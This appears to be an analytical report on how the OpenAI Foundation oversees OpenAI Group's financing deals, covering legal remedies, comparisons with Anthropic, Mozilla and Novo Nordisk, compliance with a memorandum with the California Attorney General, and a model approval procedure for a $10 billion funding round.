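Hansmann and Thomsen, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), found in Danish data from 2003 to 2008 that companies performed better when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management. This finding may apply more widely. Foundation directors who don't help run the business may judge it more objectively. At OpenAI, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker names two who don't, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

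In 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors decided to leave after failing to agree with its controlling foundation on changes to the board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The foundation prevailed, unlike OpenAI's board in 2023. Novo Nordisk had large profits, and no investor was offering to hire its entire staff, as one had at OpenAI.

### Four structures compared

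The entries for Anthropic describe its structure after the listing, apart from enforcement, which rests on the trust's lawyers' 2023 account.

| | Who appoints directors? | Who approves new shares? | Who can override the mission holder? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints all of them | The company's board; also the Foundation for most stock with a vote on directors | Nobody can remove the Foundation's directors, but a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove some company directors | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
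| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share normally decides the other three | The company's board | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | The company and large, long-term stockholders |
| Mozilla | The foundation appoints all of them | The company's board, under a foundation that owns every share | No investor | California's attorney general and the federal tax authority |
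| Novo Nordisk | Stockholders, with 77% of votes held by the foundation; employees elect some | Stockholders, or the board within limits they set | No investor | The Danish Business Authority |

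## What remedies exist or have been proposed when oversight fails?

The nonprofit board can replace the people responsible, a state attorney general can sue the charity's directors, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can tax insiders or revoke the charity's tax exemption. These remedies usually come too late to undo a financing deal, because investors who have paid for their shares have rights too. Most reform proposals therefore try to give the nonprofit better information or more say before the company signs a deal.

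### Who can act after a failure

A nonprofit board can act fastest. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time, and the new directors could end unfinished talks, dismiss executives or sue anyone who had misled the company. But the Foundation's directors may have supported the deal themselves, and the events of 2023 showed how hard it is to discipline a chief executive whom staff and investors support. An outvoted director can complain to an attorney general or perhaps sue, but should probably sue before leaving, since Musk and Shivon Zilis could not bring their self-dealing claim after leaving OpenAI.

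State attorneys general are the main outside enforcers. They can generally demand documents and ask a court to stop a transaction, remove directors or make them repay the charity. They can also hire outside experts. The Delaware Department of Justice, for example, hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the recapitalisation.

The attorneys general had unusual bargaining power in that case because OpenAI wanted their agreement before going ahead. They also had plenty of time, whereas a funding round can go from term sheet to closing in weeks. Delaware's review took more than a year, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half.

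Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI, the attorney general can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco if OpenAI breaks a commitment, without first proving that a director breached a fiduciary duty. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general's promise not to object to the recapitalisation depended on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information. But the memorandum sets no fines, and most financing decisions fall outside its specific commitments.

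Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the attorneys general could also, in principle, intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. A case about an ordinary share sale would be hard to win, because a poor price alone doesn't show that directors breached their duties.

The IRS can tax insiders on excess benefits and revoke a charity's tax exemption. Revocation would hurt the Foundation more than the executives who negotiated a bad deal, because the Foundation could owe tax on its income and donors could no longer deduct their gifts. The IRS can't appoint directors or cancel a contract. It also relies heavily on annual returns, which arrive late. The Foundation's first return since the October 2025 recapitalisation became public only in December 2026, in a *New York Times* report quoted by Slashdot.

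Donors can rarely sue, because they normally give up their rights over the money when they donate it. The main exception is a gift with written conditions that the donor kept the right to enforce. Musk claimed that his donations carried such conditions, but he sued too late. A donor who wants a charity to keep control of its subsidiary would be better protected by writing that condition into the gift agreement, for example by requiring the charity to return the money if it gives up control.

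### When does a charity lose control of a joint venture?

Tax law offers a more precise test of control for charities that go into business with investors. In Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), the IRS compared two hypothetical nonprofit hospitals. Each put all its assets into an LLC that it owned jointly with a for-profit company.

The first hospital kept its tax exemption. It appointed three of the LLC's five directors, the LLC's documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an independent firm managed the business.

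The second hospital appointed only three of the LLC's six directors. A subsidiary of the for-profit partner managed the business under a contract that it alone could renew, and nothing obliged the LLC to put charity first. This hospital lost its exemption, even though it would have used its share of the profits for charity.

Real arrangements can fall between these examples. In 1996 St. David's, a nonprofit hospital system in Austin, Texas, formed a partnership with the hospital company HCA. Each appointed half of the governing board, and an HCA subsidiary ran the hospitals day to day. St. David's could therefore block a board decision but not force one through. The IRS revoked St. David's tax exemption, and St. David's sued.

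In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court set aside a trial judge's ruling for St. David's. The court held that a charity that cedes control to a for-profit partner can lose its tax exemption however much good its hospitals do, but it found the evidence of control too disputed to settle without a trial. A jury sided with St. David's in 2004, so the charity did not permanently lose its exemption, but the case still shows the risk of weak control.

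On paper, OpenAI's capped-profit structure resembled the first hospital's because the nonprofit owned the manager and the mission ranked above profit. In practice, Microsoft's veto and computing power weakened the nonprofit's control. No IRS ruling on that arrangement is public.

The test applies less directly to OpenAI today because its main business became a corporation in October 2025. For this purpose, the IRS treats a partnership's activities as the partners' own, but it usually treats a corporation as separate from its stockholders. The distinction between blocking and starting a decision is still useful, because the Foundation can block the six actions on its approval list but can't order the Group to approach a different investor or ask for better terms. To get either, it has to persuade the Group's directors or replace them.

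### Limits on what executives can negotiate

A written delegation of authority would address the problem of executives committing the company to large deals, or changing the terms, without board approval. For example, executives might be allowed to sign computing contracts of up to $100 million alone, but need a board committee's approval for contracts up to $1 billion and the full board's approval above that. The rule would have to count related contracts together. Otherwise, executives could split a $9 billion purchase into ten contracts of $900 million and never need the full board's approval.

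OpenAI may already have such a rule, but it is not public. The memorandum requires "robust corporate governance guidelines" without mentioning spending thresholds.

A negotiating mandate, which is prior authorisation for one set of talks, can rule out subjects as well as prices. In 2022, Altman had a plan to end the nonprofit's formal control. A mandate could have kept that plan out of his talks with Microsoft until the nonprofit board had discussed it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's board issues such mandates.

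Early notice of term sheets would help directors who otherwise first see a deal when it is nearly finished, as Trans Union's directors did in 1980. A rule could require executives to send the board every draft within a day of receiving it, and before anyone signs an exclusivity clause.

OpenAI has part of this safeguard. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and does not sit on the Group's board, can attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He must receive everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any additional information about safety and security. A one-off paper on a funding round might fit neither description, though he could hear the directors discuss it. And if executives have not yet told the Group's board about a term sheet, he will not learn of it by attending meetings.

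### Advisers and staff who work for the nonprofit

A nonprofit board needs its own lawyers and bankers when the company's advisers have a reason to want the deal, as Macmillan's advisers did. OpenAI's nonprofit had its own financial advisers for the recapitalisation, but it is unclear whether it uses any for ordinary funding rounds. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit board has its own lawyers.

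Under one safeguard in the memorandum, directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer provides the training together with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the charity's directors how to supervise the company.

Dedicated oversight staff would make part-time directors less dependent on executives for information. In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

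The Foundation could afford the staff. The Group must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. In March 2026, the Foundation also planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten lawyers and analysts at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of $1 billion. The Foundation should probably hire some of them itself, because staff on loan from the Group might hesitate to criticise executives they will later work for.

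The Safety and Security Committee is the best evidence that a nonprofit committee can use power over the company without causing a crisis. Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, caused other delays by asking for more information, and met no resistance. The memorandum gives no committee of the Foundation a similar right over financing.

### Did OpenAI meet the memorandum's other requirements?

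The memorandum also sets rules for the boards' membership, training and contact with the attorney general. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each in September 2026, using public information.

| Requirement | Rating in September 2026 | Change by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, within a year | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
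| Independent majority on the Group's board | Potentially noncompliant | None known |
| Audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees, all with independent directors only | Compliance uncertain | None known |
| Free staff and resources for the Foundation | Potentially noncompliant | None known |
| Annual training for directors on both boards | Presumed compliant | None known |
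| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Presumed compliant | None known |
| Public report on the mission at least once a year | To be determined | No public sign of a report |

The assessment found that Kolter was the only director who served only on the nonprofit board, and OpenAI had not yet named a second. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI systems with human interests from 2017 to 2021. He joined about seven weeks before the late October deadline.

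Christiano's appointment may not technically satisfy the California text, which calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on that board. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. Delaware's version requires two directors who are not on the company's board, which the Foundation now has. The difference has little practical effect, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) now sit on both boards, compared with eight of ten (80%) if an existing director had left the Group's board instead. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum".

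The required meetings may be the attorney general's best way to learn about financing, since most deals don't trigger the 21-day notice. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet twice a year, and senior people from the Group every quarter. The two sides agree on the agenda, and neither has published what they discuss.

Of the memorandum's requirements, the annual report matters most to outsiders. Delaware's statute requires a PBC to report only every two years, and only to its stockholders, while the memorandum requires a fully public report at least once a year. Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon after October 2026, a year after the recapitalisation. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. The Foundation's tax return can't replace the report because it covers the charity's finances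 and grants rather than the company's progress towards the mission.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how directors handle their duties to both boards and which of them the company considers independent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) made the related point that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could publish the date its directors authorised each large fundraising deal without revealing anything an investor would want to keep secret.

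Anthropic has already published a comparable document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It assesses the company's progress under five headings and ends with comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it includes the overseers' views as well as the executives'. But none of the headings concerns fundraising, so a similar report from OpenAI might reveal little about how its directors approve financing.

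### Can the same people oversee themselves?

The main objection to OpenAI's structure is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves and are unlikely to remove themselves for approving a bad deal. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's power over the Group's board would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors who sit on both boards became loyal mainly to the company.

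Delaware law does not relax a director's duties because they serve on two boards. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a company called Signal owned just over half of another, UOP, and wanted to buy the rest. Two directors who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, and concluded that Signal could pay up to $24 a share and still make a good investment. Signal offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court found that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP's minority stockholders. It added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had used an independent committee to negotiate.

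Directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group could face a similar problem whenever a deal suits the Group but not the Foundation. They would have to judge the deal for both, and there might be no one arguing only for the Foundation.

Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and doubts that structure makes much difference, arguing that all three end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of financial interest. Kolter testified that his committee had delayed releases, which suggests her claim is too broad for safety decisions. But there is no public example of OpenAI's nonprofit delaying or rejecting an investment for the sake of its mission.

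The best argument for shared directors is that they know more, because they hear about forecasts, contracts and funding problems at the Group's board meetings without waiting for executives to send the Foundation a summary. Shared directors also make deadlock less likely. If two entirely separate boards disagreed about a $20 billion round while the company was running out of cash, employees and investors might have to choose a side, as they did in 2023.

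The information argument is the weaker of the two, because an observer can hear the same discussions without becoming a company director, and Kolter and Christiano already attend as observers. Deadlock is a more serious risk, but it comes from giving the charity a veto. A separate committee could not block a deal if it only had to give its opinion before the vote.

The Foundation could keep its shared directors for most work and ask the two nonprofit-only directors to review large financing deals. Both are AI researchers, so they would need financial advisers, and a third member with fundraising experience would help. One of the two, Christiano, may have limited time because he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters concerning OpenAI.

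Such a committee would be useful when other directors have personal interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a contract with it about two months after the memorandum. The page gives the contract's value as $20 billion, twice the figure in an earlier press report. A rule that counted every non-employee as independent would have let D'Angelo review the contract.

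### What stricter approval would cost

A review that delayed closing by ten days might force a company with only a month of cash left to accept worse terms. At its reported burn rate of $45 billion a year, OpenAI uses about $1.2 billion of cash in ten days, though it would use that money with or without a review. A ten-day delay would have mattered little in the autumn 2026 round, which OpenAI was still trying to complete on 1 December after more than two months. For emergencies, the rule could allow a 48-hour review if the directors recorded why they needed to hurry.

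Confidentiality is a smaller problem at OpenAI than it would be if the boards had no members in common, because nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would see the deal anyway. The additional people who would learn of it are the two nonprofit-only directors, their lawyers and their bankers, perhaps a dozen in all. After a stock market listing, a leak from any of them could lead to insider trading.

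Investors may dislike the added uncertainty and ask for a lower price. Executives can limit this by explaining the procedure at the first meeting, because investors accept a known ten-day review more easily than an unexpected objection on the day of signing.

### A model procedure for a $10 billion round

Suppose OpenAI Group wants to sell $10 billion of preferred stock that carries no vote on directors. The sale would not normally need the Foundation's written approval, so the procedure below lets the Foundation's independent directors object to the sale but not veto it. The dates and amounts are invented.

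Before talks begin, the Group's board authorises executives to raise up to $10 billion within 60 days, at a valuation of at least $1.1 trillion before the new money. It forbids them from offering investors a veto over mergers or a promised release date. If they raised the full $10 billion at the minimum valuation, investors would receive 0.9% of the company, and a 22% stake held by the Foundation would fall to 21.8%.

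| When | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before talks | The Group's board sets the amount, minimum price, time limit and forbidden terms | Illustration, modelled on section 152 of Delaware's corporation law |
| Before talks | Directors and executives disclose any interest in likely investors, and those with a conflict withdraw | Section 144 of the same law; the *Haley* ruling |
| Within 24 hours of a draft term sheet | Executives send it to both boards, and nobody signs an exclusivity clause | Illustration, prompted by *Van Gorkom* |
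| Days 2 to 7 | The Foundation's two nonprofit-only directors study the draft with their own lawyers and bankers | Illustration; the memorandum lets the Foundation ask the Group for resources |
| Day 7 | Lawyers check whether any term needs the Foundation's written approval or 21 days' notice to the attorney general | Memorandum |
| Day 8 | The two directors give the Group's board a written opinion | Illustration, prompted by *Weinberger* |
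| Day 10 | The Group's board votes, and records its reasons and the alternatives it rejected | Delaware law requires the vote; the record follows the IRS's test for a fair price |
| Before signing | Executives return to the board if any important term has changed | Illustration, prompted by Altman's 2021 email to Microsoft |
| After closing | OpenAI describes the deal at its next meeting with the attorney general and in its annual report | The memorandum requires both; covering financing is an illustration |

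If the investor asks on day five for a veto over mergers, the executives can't agree, because the board has forbidden it. They can ask the board to change the mandate, but the Foundation's two independent directors would see the request and could explain how the change would affect the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a safer developer.
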